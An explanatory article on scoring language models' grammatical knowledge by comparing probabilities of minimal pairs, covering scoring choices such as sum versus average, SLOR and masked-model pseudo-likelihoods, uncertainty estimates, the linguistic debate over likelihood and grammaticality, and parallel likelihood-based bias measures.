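# Scoring a language model's grammar by comparing the likelihood of grammatical and ungrammatical phrases, and reporting the score beside a bias measure

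## What does it mean to score grammar by comparing likelihoods?

Likelihood comparison tests whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned the grammar of a language. A researcher takes two phrases that differ in one respect, one grammatical and the other not, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. If the grammatical phrase is more probable, that is evidence that the model has learned the rule, and thousands of such comparisons yield a grammar score. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) describe this as the most common way to test whether models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical strings. Researchers can also measure social bias this way, by comparing a stereotyped phrase with its counterpart. Since 2019, some researchers who try to reduce bias in models have reported both scores, because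 a change that lowers the measured bias can also damage the model's grammar.

### What a language model computes

A language model assigns a probability to any string of words. Most models do this from left to right, predicting one token at a time. A token is a word, or a piece of one if the word is long or rare. After "The keys on the", the model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability of coming next, perhaps a fairly high one for "table", a lower one for "cabinet" and a tiny one for "although". The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

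Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 0.05 to "The" as a first word, 0.001 to "keys" after it, 0.05 to "on", 0.4 to "the", 0.001 to "cabinet" and 0.2 to "are". The product for "The keys on the cabinet are" is two in ten billion. Longer strings get far smaller numbers still, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(string) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

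The result is the string's log-probability, which is negative because probabilities lie below 1. The closer it is to zero, the more likely the string. For the example it is −22.33 (using natural logarithms, here and below).

Changing the last word gives "The keys on the cabinet is", which has the same first five tokens. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.05, the log-probability of the string is −23.72. The two strings form a minimal pair, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) defines as two sentences that differ in exactly one element, one of which breaks a grammatical rule. Here the rule is that a verb must agree with its subject in number, and the subject is "keys". The example is harder than it looks because a program that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would choose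 "is".

Researchers say that a model "prefers" the grammatical string, meaning only that it assigns that string the higher probability. A stricter test would require the model to assign zero probability to anything ungrammatical, but Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, set that aside as impractical because most applications need to tolerate some errors. They require only that the grammatical sentence be more probable than a closely matched ungrammatical one.

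### Grammatical, acceptable, likely

A string is grammatical when the rules of the language allow it. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) describes grammaticality as a theoretical construction, which linguists usually treat as a yes-or-no property. Acceptability is speakers' judgment of whether a sentence sounds right, and it comes in degrees. The linguist Noam Chomsky separated the two in 1965 and, as *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024) recounts, listed memory limits, intonation and style among the other things that affect acceptability. "The key the guest the porter greeted lost has turned up" obeys the rules of English, yet most readers will stumble over it. People also sometimes say ungrammatical things like "the key to the cabinets are", and Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs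 to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, note that such errors persist when people judge sentences for acceptability. Since nobody can observe grammaticality directly, linguists mostly infer it from acceptability judgments, and people often use the two words interchangeably.

A sentence's likelihood is also different from its grammaticality. Chomsky's 1957 example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which nobody had any reason to say but which speakers recognize as well formed, unlike the same words in reverse order. Besides grammar, Li and Kim list word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and knowledge of the world as factors that affect a model's probabilities. A short, ordinary sentence with a mistake can easily be more probable than a long, correct one about an unusual subject.

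This is why the score uses pairs. If both strings have the same length and nearly the same words, most of these influences are equal for the two, and the remaining difference should mainly reflect the grammatical contrast. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) write in *BLiMP* that a sentence's probability can serve as a proxy for its acceptability only if the researcher controls for factors such as length and choice of words.

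The control is never quite perfect, because changing a word usually changes the meaning a little. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give an example. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, makes "The moon emerge" more probable than "The moons emerge", although only the latter is grammatical. The grammatical sentence is about several moons, and people seldom write about more than one.

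### Two forms of the score

Pair accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which the model gives the grammatical string the higher probability. The log-ratio is the log-probability of the grammatical string minus that of the ungrammatical one. Its size measures how strongly the model favors one string over the other, and it is negative when the ungrammatical string is more probable. The table shows both measures for three invented pairs.

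| Grammatical string | Ungrammatical string | Log-probabilities | Log-ratio | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys on the cabinet are | The keys on the cabinet is | −22.33 and −23.72 | 1.39 | yes |
| The dogs bark | The dogs barks | −14.20 and −17.70 | 3.50 | yes |
| The pilot behind the trucks waits | The pilot behind the trucks wait | −31.60 and −31.00 | −0.60 | no |

The model is right on two pairs out of three, so its pair accuracy is 67%. The mean log-ratio is (1.39 + 3.50 − 0.60) / 3 = 1.43. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a log-ratio turns it back into ordinary odds. In the first pair, "are" is four times as likely as "is", which matches the 0.2 and 0.05 of the earlier example. In the second, the correct string is 33 times as likely as the incorrect one. In the third, the incorrect string is 1.8 times as likely as the correct one.

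*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), a collection of minimal pairs in 101 languages, reports both pair accuracy and the mean log-ratio, and treats the mean log-ratio as a measure of the model's certainty. The two scores can disagree. A second model with a log-ratio of 0.10 on each of the three pairs would have a pair accuracy of 100%, higher than the first model's, but would make each correct string only 1.1 times as likely as the incorrect one. The first model has a much higher mean log-ratio, largely because of the pair about dogs. Pair accuracy ignores the size of a preference, while the mean log-ratio lets one very easy pair offset a failure on another.

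Guessing gives a pair accuracy of about 50%, so a score well below that shows a consistent preference for the form the test counts as ungrammatical. Babarytskyi and colleagues tested 19 models on Ukrainian and found an average pair accuracy of 0.951 on subject–verb agreement but only 0.153 on the vocative, the form a name takes when the speaker is addressing that person. Standard Ukrainian requires "Olezhe" when calling a man named Oleh, but in about six out of seven vocative pairs the models gave the plain form, such as "Oleh", a higher probability.

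### The same comparison as a measure of bias

A researcher can measure bias in the same way by comparing the likelihoods of a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped string instead of a grammatical and an ungrammatical one. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as common and explain it with the example "Boys are good at math" against "Girls are good at math". *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a widely used test, has 1,508 such pairs about groups in the United States, and the sentences in each pair differ only in the words that identify the group. The bias score takes the same two forms as the grammar score. For *CrowS-Pairs*, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports both how often the stereotyped sentence is the likelier of the two and how far apart their likelihoods are.

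Grammar pairs and bias pairs use the same arithmetic but have different ideal scores. In a grammar pair, one string is a mistake, so the ideal pair accuracy is 100%, and a large positive log-ratio is good. In a bias pair, both strings are correct sentences and ideally the model favors neither, so it should prefer the stereotype in 50% of pairs and have log-ratios near zero.

A bias pair is also harder to interpret. Stepanova and colleagues measured the log-probability per token that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, assigns to "are good at math". It was −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls". The difference of −0.33 suggests that the model associates girls with being good at math, contrary to the usual stereotype. When they changed "good" to "bad", the values were −3.26 and −2.78, so the model associated girls with being bad at math as well. Between 17% and 30% of stereotypes produced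 this kind of contradiction across the models and languages they tested. This is probably because a single comparison mixes a general tilt towards one group with the specific link between that group and the attribute. To correct for this, they subtract the second difference from the first, which gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, a slight lean towards the stereotype.

### A preference between two supplied strings

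Both kinds of score record which of two strings supplied by the researcher a model makes more probable. Neither uses text the model writes itself. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy example to show how such a score can differ from how often the model would write correct grammar. In the example, "The keys to the cabinet" has only four possible continuations: "are", "is", "exist" and "exists". The model correctly gives "are" a higher probability than "is", but it also gives "exists" a higher probability than "exist". A test that contains only the first pair gives the model a perfect score, and a test that contains both gives it 50%. If the two correct verbs have a combined probability of 0.7, the same model will write a correct verb 70% of the time.

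Newman and colleagues found this effect when they tested the largest version of GPT-2 on agreement sentences from *BLiMP*. With the verbs the test supplied, the model chose the correct form in 91% of cases. With more than a thousand verbs, all counted equally, the figure fell to 75%. When they weighted each verb by how likely the model was to use it, the correct forms had 82% of the probability. A pair score can therefore overstate how well a model follows a rule, or understate it if the model would hardly ever produce the supplied verbs in that place.

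A model that writes fluently may still fail to recognize errors. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, found that models which translated competently into well-resourced languages were near chance at judging whether a given sentence was correct, and tended to accept it. That test requires an explicit judgment from the model, whereas a likelihood comparison requires only its output probabilities, as Jumelet and colleagues point out in a talk on their benchmark. Explicit judgments, samples of the model's own text and preferences between two given strings are different kinds of evidence, and a good result on one does not automatically carry over to the others.

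### How the method developed

This line of work began in 2016, when Linzen and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and checked whether a language model gave a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with its subject than to the incorrect form. Their model, a recurrent neural network of the kind then standard, erred in 6.78% of cases and did worse than chance on the hardest ones, in which several distracting nouns stood between subject and verb. Large models now make few such errors in English, and Jumelet and colleagues report 99% accuracy for the biggest Llama 3 model. In 2018, Marvin and Linzen used templates instead of found sentences to generate about 350,000 pairs, and added tests of reflexives such as "themselves" and words such as "ever" that normally need a negation. In 2019, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues scored grammar and gender stereotyping side by side, both as log-ratios,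 in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*. *BLiMP*, which appeared in its final form in 2020, widened the English test to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each and remains the usual reference point. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that the method has spread to Russian, Quebec French and more than a hundred other languages.

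## How is the score computed, and which choices change it?

A program called a tokenizer first splits each string into tokens. A model that reads from left to right then processes the whole string once and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. The scoring program takes the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in the string, adds up their logarithms, and compares the grammatical string's total with the ungrammatical string's.

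*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the same procedure for multiple-choice tests, where the software scores each answer and counts the likeliest as the model's choice. A grammar pair can be treated as a question with two answers. If the strings differ only in their last token, as in "The keys on the cabinet are" and "The keys on the cabinet is", one pass over the shared words gives both probabilities.

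The researcher still has to make several choices. Most change the score by a point or two, but one can change it by more than fifty points.

### Where a string begins and ends

Nothing precedes the first token, so the model has nothing to predict it from. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, put a start-of-text marker in front of the string so the model can assign the first real token a probability. The marker's own score does not enter the total. If both strings open with the same word, adding the marker changes little. It matters more for a bias pair such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math", because without it the total leaves out how likely a text is to open with "Boys" or "Girls" and counts only how well the remaining words fit.

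The total is a prefix probability, the probability that a text begins with this string, whatever follows. The total for "The dogs bark" therefore includes the probability of "The dogs bark at strangers" and of every other text that opens with those words. A finished sentence is less probable than the same words as a prefix, because the sentence also has to end there. To score the finished sentence, the researcher adds the period as another token, and an end-of-text marker if nothing else should follow.

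Scoring the final period can change the log-ratio. In the first section's invented example, the log-ratio of "The dogs bark" to "The dogs barks" was 3.50. Suppose the model gives a period a probability of 0.3 after the correct string and 0.1 after the incorrect one. Including the period then adds log(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, and raises the log-ratio to 4.60, although the pair was meant to test only the verb.

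### Scoring only the point where the strings diverge

Words that both strings share at the start add the same amount to each total, so they cancel out. Shared words after the difference do not cancel, because the model predicts them from different contexts. Warstadt and colleagues illustrate this with "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.04 after "The cats" and "are" only 0.02. At the verb, the log-ratio is −0.69. If "numerous" is ten times as likely after "are" as after "is", it adds 2.30, and the log-ratio of the full sentences is 1.61. The full-sentence method counts the pair as correct even though the model gave the wrong verb a higher probability.

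Two other methods score only a critical word. The one-prefix method, which Linzen and colleagues used in 2016, gives the model one opening, such as "The cat", and compares the probabilities of two continuations, such as "eats" and "eat". The two-prefix method compares the probability of one word, "eats", after "The cat" and after "The cats". The score then leaves out the probability of the word that differs, "cat" or "cats". That would help with pairs like "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", where a model's preference for the singular noun can hide its knowledge of the correct verb form.

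When Warstadt and colleagues compared the full-sentence and prefix methods on the parts of *BLiMP* that suit them, average scores were similar. However, Transformer-XL, a model from 2019, did much worse on subject–verb agreement with full sentences than with prefixes, which suggests that the irrelevant words at the end often reversed a correct preference. GPT-2 did better with full sentences on the rules for pronouns such as "himself". Warstadt and colleagues saw no strong argument against using full sentences alone. Full sentences are also more practical, because the prefix methods work only if the critical word, and nothing earlier, reveals the mistake, which excludes many kinds of pair. Jumelet and colleagues also chose full sentences for their multilingual test because the same measure then covers languages that put the verb before the subject.

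### Sum or average?

Each additional token lowers the summed log-probability, so other things being equal the sum favors the string with fewer tokens. *BLiMP* (Warstadt and colleagues) matches the two strings in length, but it counts entries in its own vocabulary rather than tokens, so "visit" and "drop by" both have length one. Single words can also differ in their number of tokens. The tokenizer used in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) splits "only" into "on" and "ly" but leaves "even" whole.

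Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens gives an average per token. The sum and the average always rank two strings the same way if the strings have the same number of tokens. Hu and colleagues call the sum the implicit standard for minimal pairs, and *BLiMP* itself uses it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the HELM evaluation suite, instead counts a *BLiMP* pair as correct when the grammatical sentence has the higher average. *CxMP* (2026), a test of whether models understand grammatical constructions, also uses the average. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) describes the sum as the established score for language models but divides by length for translation models.

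Different ways of computing the score can disagree. This example uses the grammatical sentence "Only Ann ever complains" and the ungrammatical "Even Ann ever complains". The second is ungrammatical because "ever" needs a word like "only" or a negation before it. The table gives invented log-probabilities for two models. Model A has learned the rule, so it gives "ever" a higher probability after "Only Ann" than after "Even Ann". Model B has not learned it and gives "ever" the same probability after both.

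| Token | Model A, "Only…" | Model A, "Even…" | Model B, "Only…" | Model B, "Even…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On / Even | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| ly | −3.0 | (none) | −3.0 | (none) |
| Ann | −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| ever | −6.0 | −7.5 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| complains | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| **Sum** | −28.0 | −26.5 | −29.0 | −26.0 |
| **Average** | −5.60 | −6.63 | −5.80 | −6.50 |

Both models fail when the strings are compared by sum, because the extra token "ly" lowers the grammatical string's sum by more than Model A's advantage on "ever" raises it. Both pass when the strings are compared by average, but Model B passes only because "ly" is easier to predict than the other tokens and so raises the grammatical string's average. The two-prefix method separates the models by comparing only the scores for "ever". Model A scores "ever" 1.5 higher in the grammatical context, and Model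 B scores it the same in both contexts.

Sindlinger and colleagues found similar effects when they trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and scored the same pairs both ways. On reflexives, the largest model's pair accuracy was 75.0% with the sum and 62.1% with the average. Their tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexives as one, so the sum lowers the score of "himself" and makes a pair easier whenever "himself" is the mistake. On words such as "ever", accuracy was lower with the sum (86%) than with the average (99%), because the word that permits "ever" lengthens the grammatical sentence.

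They also trained models on text from which they had removed the sentences that illustrate the rule. On "ever" and similar words, one of these models, with a budget of 1.3 billion tokens, scored 46% with the sum and 87% with the average. The smallest scored 18% and 75%. They treat the high scores with the average as spurious, and those scores can hardly reflect knowledge of the rule. The test had only 100 pairs, but gaps of 41 and 57 points are far too large to be noise.

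*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar overcorrection for verbs whose singular form takes two tokens and whose plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the average for the singular was always higher than the plural's score, so a researcher who used the average would conclude that the model always chooses the singular, whatever the subject. Neither method is neutral. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) found that differences in token count biased the accuracy of methods that use sentence probabilities in general.

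One compromise between the sum and the average is a dampened penalty, which divides the sum by ((5 + N)/6)^0.8, where N is the number of tokens. This divisor grows more slowly than N, so it corrects for length less than averaging does. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) compared all three and found that the choice made less difference than in earlier work, possibly because the earlier studies compared sentences of very different lengths.

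The simplest check is to score separately the pairs whose two phrases have the same number of tokens. If a model's accuracy on those pairs is close to its accuracy on the whole test, the choice between summing and averaging token log-probabilities has distorted the score little.

### Subtracting word frequency: SLOR

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for rare words as well as for length. Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed it in 2012. For a string s of N tokens, the formula is

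SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − (log u(token 1) + log u(token 2) + … + log u(token N))] / N

where P(s) is the probability the model gives the string and u is the frequency of each token in ordinary text, regardless of context. Hu and colleagues show that this equals the average amount by which the preceding words raise or lower a token's log-probability, compared with its frequency alone. A rare word that fits its context well can therefore score higher than a common word that fits badly.

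SLOR needs frequency estimates, ideally from the model's training text. Hu and colleagues had no access to that text, so they counted tokens in a million items from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and repeated the count with each model's tokenizer.

SLOR was designed for unpaired sentences, where nothing else controls for length and vocabulary. In a minimal pair, it matters only if the two strings contain different tokens. *BLiMP* contrasts "Which bikes is John fixing?" with "Which is John fixing bikes?" These contain the same words, so their word frequencies and length are the same, and SLOR and the sum must rank the two strings the same way. The "Only Ann" and "Even Ann" strings have different lengths, and SLOR still divides by length, so it has some of the average's problem. With invented log-frequencies of −6.0 for "On", −7.5 for "ly", −7.0 for "Even", −10.0 for "Ann", −8.0 for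 "ever" and −12.0 for "complains", Model B's SLOR is 2.90 for the grammatical string and 2.75 for the ungrammatical one, so it passes again without having learned the rule.

### Models that fill in masked words

Some models, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, do not read from left to right. Training hides some words of a text behind a mask, and the model learns to guess them from the words on both sides. Such a model has no direct way to give a sentence a probability. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. For "The dogs bark" they make three copies, hide a different word in each, take the log-probability of the hidden word given the other two, and add up the results:

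PLL(s) = log p(token 1 | all other tokens) + log p(token 2 | all other tokens) + …

The model predicts each token while the later ones are visible, so the sum is not the log-probability of the sentence. Computing it also takes one pass per token instead of one per sentence. It worked well as a grammar score, with BERT and its successor RoBERTa beating GPT-2 by up to 3.9 points on *BLiMP*, and by about 10 points on two of the harder areas of grammar.

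Kauf and Ivanova found that hiding one token at a time inflates the scores of rare words that are split into several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and "so" is easy to predict when "uven" and "ir" are visible. On their test sentences, longer strings even tended to score as more probable than shorter ones, when a likelihood should do the opposite. To correct this, they hide the target token and all later tokens of the same word. They also tried hiding the whole word, but that penalized split words too heavily.

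| Model | Original | Hide later pieces of the word | Hide the whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| BERT (large) | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 |

The table gives *BLiMP* accuracies in percent. The differences are small because *BLiMP* controls its pairs tightly, but a one-point drop in grammar accuracy from debiasing would be hard to distinguish from the effect of changing the scoring formula. Both versions of the formula remain in use. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) masks from left to right within words, while *CxMP* cites the original method. Kauf and Ivanova list the bias test *CrowS-Pairs* among the studies that rely on pseudo-log-likelihoods, so the inflation can affect bias scores too. This can happen when one group's name splits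 into more tokens than another's.

The score can also depend on temperature, a number by which the researcher divides the model's raw outputs before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *More Room for Language* (2024) follows earlier work that found *BLiMP* results depend greatly on temperature and proposed searching for the best value for each model. Temperature affects the results because a full score adds up the log-probabilities of many tokens, and temperature changes some of them more than others. If the search uses the test pairs themselves, the resulting score is a best case.

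### What a right-or-wrong score leaves out

Pair accuracy doesn't measure the size of a preference, so a change to a model can shrink every log-ratio from 3.5 to 0.4 without changing the score. Someone using it to check whether debiasing has damaged grammar can miss damage that shows up in the log-ratios before the preference reverses in any pair.

The size of a log-ratio is informative for at least some models. Warstadt and colleagues grouped *BLiMP* pairs by the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities and found that accuracy rose fairly steadily with that difference for GPT-2 but not for their other three models. Amazon's evaluation library, fmeval, reports both the log-ratio and the binary result for the bias test *CrowS-Pairs* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*).

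The mean log-ratio can shrink because a model has become less certain about everything, with no loss specific to grammar. For example, if two strings differ only in their last token, a temperature of 2 exactly halves their log-ratio. The 1.39 by which "are" beat "is" becomes 0.69, but "are" remains the more likely word. Reading the mean log-ratio alongside the pair accuracy helps to distinguish a general loss of certainty from a loss specific to grammar.

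### Averaging over paradigms

*BLiMP* has 67 sets of pairs, called paradigms, that each test one grammatical contrast. The paradigms are all the same size, so the share of pairs a model gets right overall equals the plain average of its paradigm scores. They belong to 12 broader phenomena that differ in size; for example, argument structure has nine paradigms and irregular forms has two. GPT-2's overall accuracy was 81.5%, but averaging its 12 phenomenon scores with equal weight gives 82.8%. The choice of weights can matter more in a test with paradigms of unequal size.

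An average also hides large differences. GPT-2 scored 99.6% on the agreement of words like "themselves" but 70.6% on island effects, which are limits on where a question word can come from. In the paradigms that contrast "that" with question words such as "what", Warstadt and colleagues found that all their models more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, and failed when it had a gap it should not have. Averaging over these paradigms can suggest partial knowledge when the model mostly has one fixed preference.

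### How certain is a pair accuracy?

If pairs were independent, the standard error of an accuracy p over n pairs would be √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval would extend about two standard errors either side. The interval would be ±2.5 points for an accuracy of 80% on a paradigm of 1,000 pairs, and ±0.3 points for GPT-2's 81.5% on all of *BLiMP*.

The pairs are not independent, because a script fills the same template with different words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) notes that *BLiMP*'s templates often produce sentences with little structural variety. If a model mishandles a template, it will probably miss hundreds of pairs together. Warstadt and colleagues assume that 1,000 pairs are enough to limit random noise. That is reasonable for the exact sentences in the test, but the score is weak evidence of how the model would do on a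 differently worded test of the same rule. Older tests reuse words even more heavily. Marvin and Linzen built all their pairs from a vocabulary of under 200 items.

A better interval comes from resampling whole groups of pairs, such as paradigms. The researcher draws 67 paradigms at random from the 67, allowing repeats, averages their scores, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. If paradigm scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval is nearly ±5 points, about sixteen times as wide as the naive one. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a study of logic problems, similarly reports the number of distinct logical forms separately from the number of scored items, and resamples the forms when there are few of them. If a paradigm has only one template, a researcher can resample the verbs or nouns that recur across its pairs.

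The wide interval is suited to estimating how the model would do on other rules of English. It is too wide for comparing a model before and after debiasing, since both versions face the same pairs and a hard paradigm is hard for both. For that comparison, the researcher should compute the change in each paradigm first and then resample those changes. None of these intervals includes the variation from retraining the model with a different random seed, which takes several training runs to measure.

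### Which models return the probabilities?

The method requires the probability of every token in a string the researcher supplies. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can compute this, and most research on minimal pairs uses such models. Hu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. Researchers can use commercial models only through their owners' interfaces, and the owners decide what data those interfaces return.

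Missing probabilities were a small obstacle in 2022. Liang and colleagues could not get usable ones for five of the 30 models they tested, all of them open, while several of OpenAI's commercial models did return them. In 2024, Schwöbel and colleagues noted that many closed systems do not return the log-probability of an input string, and fmeval includes it only where it is available. The bias test in fmeval depends on that number, so systems that do not return it can get neither this kind of grammar score nor this bias score.

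*MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, found that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at a position. In that study, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not provide comparable probabilities, although DeepSeek R1's weights are public, so researchers can run it themselves. Twenty tokens are too few to score a whole sentence because the sentence's next word is often not among them. They can be enough for the one-prefix method if both candidate words are single tokens and among the 20, as "are" and "is" probably would be after "The keys on the cabinet".

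*CxMP* reports having no direct access to GPT-5's probabilities. It instead showed the model both options, labeled A and B in random order, and instructed it to choose the more likely one. The resulting percentage looks like a pair accuracy, but it is calculated from the model's answers, not from log-ratios.

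## Why should likelihood say anything about grammar?

Pair accuracy measures grammar only if higher probability is evidence of better grammar. Noam Chomsky denied this in 1957. In a passage that Hu and colleagues quote, he wrote that if someone ranked all word sequences of a given length by how closely they match the statistics of English, the grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list". His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. He argued that neither string, nor any part of it, had presumably ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical.

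Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that Chomsky's example works only if a model gives zero probability to whatever it has never seen, and statisticians had known since at least 1953 how to reserve some probability for unseen events. Pereira trained a simple model on newspaper text. The model sorts words into 16 classes and uses the classes to predict each word from the one before it. It made the grammatical string about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one. Sprouse et al. concede that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings, since even the probabilities of three-word sequences make the reversed string about 38 times less likely.

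Chomsky's claim about the ranked list could still be true, however. The two strings have the same words and the same length, so they form a controlled pair. The full list also contains strings that differ in topic and wording, and among those, grammatical and ungrammatical strings could be thoroughly mixed.

### The demand for a threshold

In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir wrote that the distinction between the likely and the grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. In Li and Kim's summary of the objection, ungrammatical sentences are rare in the training text and a model is trained only to predict that text, so an ungrammatical string may get a lower probability just because it is rare. Katzir supported his claim with queries in which a model chose a likely but ungrammatical continuation over a grammatical one.

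Other critics, Dentella, Günther and Leivada, tested the objection by asking several models whether each of 80 English sentences was correct. The models tended to say yes to everything. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), by a team that also included Hu, rescored two of those models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with minimal pairs and reported performance at or near the maximum. The differences in probability within pairs also predicted people's judgments. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

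Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the comparison was unfair because people had judged single sentences while the models were scored on pairs. They argued that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, whatever it is compared with, so if probability carries information about grammar, a threshold should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found in the same data sorted 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other, hardly better than the 59% and 56% the models had reached when asked directly.

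It is natural for a linguist to want a yes-or-no judgment on each sentence, because the dominant theories of grammar make predictions of that kind, according to *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). But the same paper warns that a model's output for a single sentence cannot measure acceptability without some kind of normalization.

A model can pass every pair and still fail the threshold test. In the first section's invented pairs about keys and dogs, the grammatical string is the more probable one in each pair. But the ungrammatical "The dogs barks", at −17.70, is more probable than the grammatical "The keys on the cabinet are", at −22.33, because it is shorter and more ordinary. Every possible threshold therefore misclassifies at least one of the four strings.

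### Messages and errors

The reply that Hu and colleagues published in 2026 begins with the text that models learn from. They suppose that text arises in two steps. A writer has a message m in mind, which has some probability P(m), and then puts it into words, either according to the rules of the language (G = 1) or with an error (G = 0). The probability of a string s is a sum over every message it might express and over both ways of expressing it:

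P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages m and over g = 0 and 1

They also need a model of errors. They assume that a writer makes an error with a small probability ε, and that each further error in the same sentence also has probability ε. At every step there are K possible errors, all equally likely. A string with two errors is therefore ε/K times as probable as a string with one.

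Now take a grammatical string s that expresses the message m, and a string s′ that expresses the same message with one error. After dropping the terms that their assumptions make negligible, the two probabilities are roughly

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m)

and the log-ratio is

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ log(K/ε)

The probability of the message appears in both lines and cancels, so the ratio depends only on how rare the error is. If ε is 1% and K is 3, the correct string is about 300 times as probable as the incorrect one, a log-ratio of 5.70, whether the message is common or strange. On this account, the log-ratio of a minimal pair estimates how rarely writers make that mistake when expressing that message.

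The equations also show why a probability threshold can't reliably separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. P(m) varies enormously between sentences, so a common message with an error in it can easily be more probable than a rare message without one.

### Which pairs qualify

The cancellation works only if the two strings share a message, so Hu and colleagues define a minimal pair more strictly than "two sentences that differ in one element". The first string must be the grammatical expression of some message. The second must be ungrammatical, exactly one error away from the first, and a reasonably likely garbling of the same message. Formally, given that the second string contains an error, the probability that the writer intended this message must be close to 1.

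Their illustration uses the eight strings formed by choosing "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gave these three lower surprisal on average than the other five, but it also tended to give lower surprisal to strings about a single moon, so the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" had lower surprisal than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

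This example, with invented numbers, shows why this would happen even if writers rarely made agreement errors. Suppose that out of every million messages, 1,000 are about the moon emerging, 100 are about a moon emerging and 2 are about several moons. Let ε be 1% again, and let K be 3, since a writer can get the article, the noun or the verb wrong. The table lists every pair of one grammatical and one ungrammatical string that differ by one change.

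| Grammatical string | Ungrammatical string | Occurrences per million | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | The moon emerge | 990 and 3.3 | 5.70 |
| The moon emerges | The moons emerges | 990 and 3.3 | 5.70 |
| A moon emerges | A moon emerge | 102 and 0.34 | 5.70 |
| A moon emerges | A moons emerges | 102 and 0.34 | 5.70 |
| The moons emerge | A moons emerge | 2.0 and 0.008 | 5.55 |
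| The moons emerge | The moon emerge | 2.0 and 3.3 | −0.51 |
| The moons emerge | The moons emerges | 2.0 and 3.3 | −0.51 |

In the last two rows, the ungrammatical string is more frequent than the grammatical one. Nearly all its occurrences are slips by writers who meant the ordinary sentence about one moon, and there are so many of these writers that their slips outnumber the correct sentences about several moons. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would be marked wrong on both pairs.

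Hu and colleagues count all seven as minimal pairs. A strict reading of their definition admits only the first five, because an ungrammatical string can have only one near-certain intended message, and for "The moon emerge" that message is about one moon. The strict reading seems more useful because, in this example, it removes exactly the pairs in which the message reverses the result.

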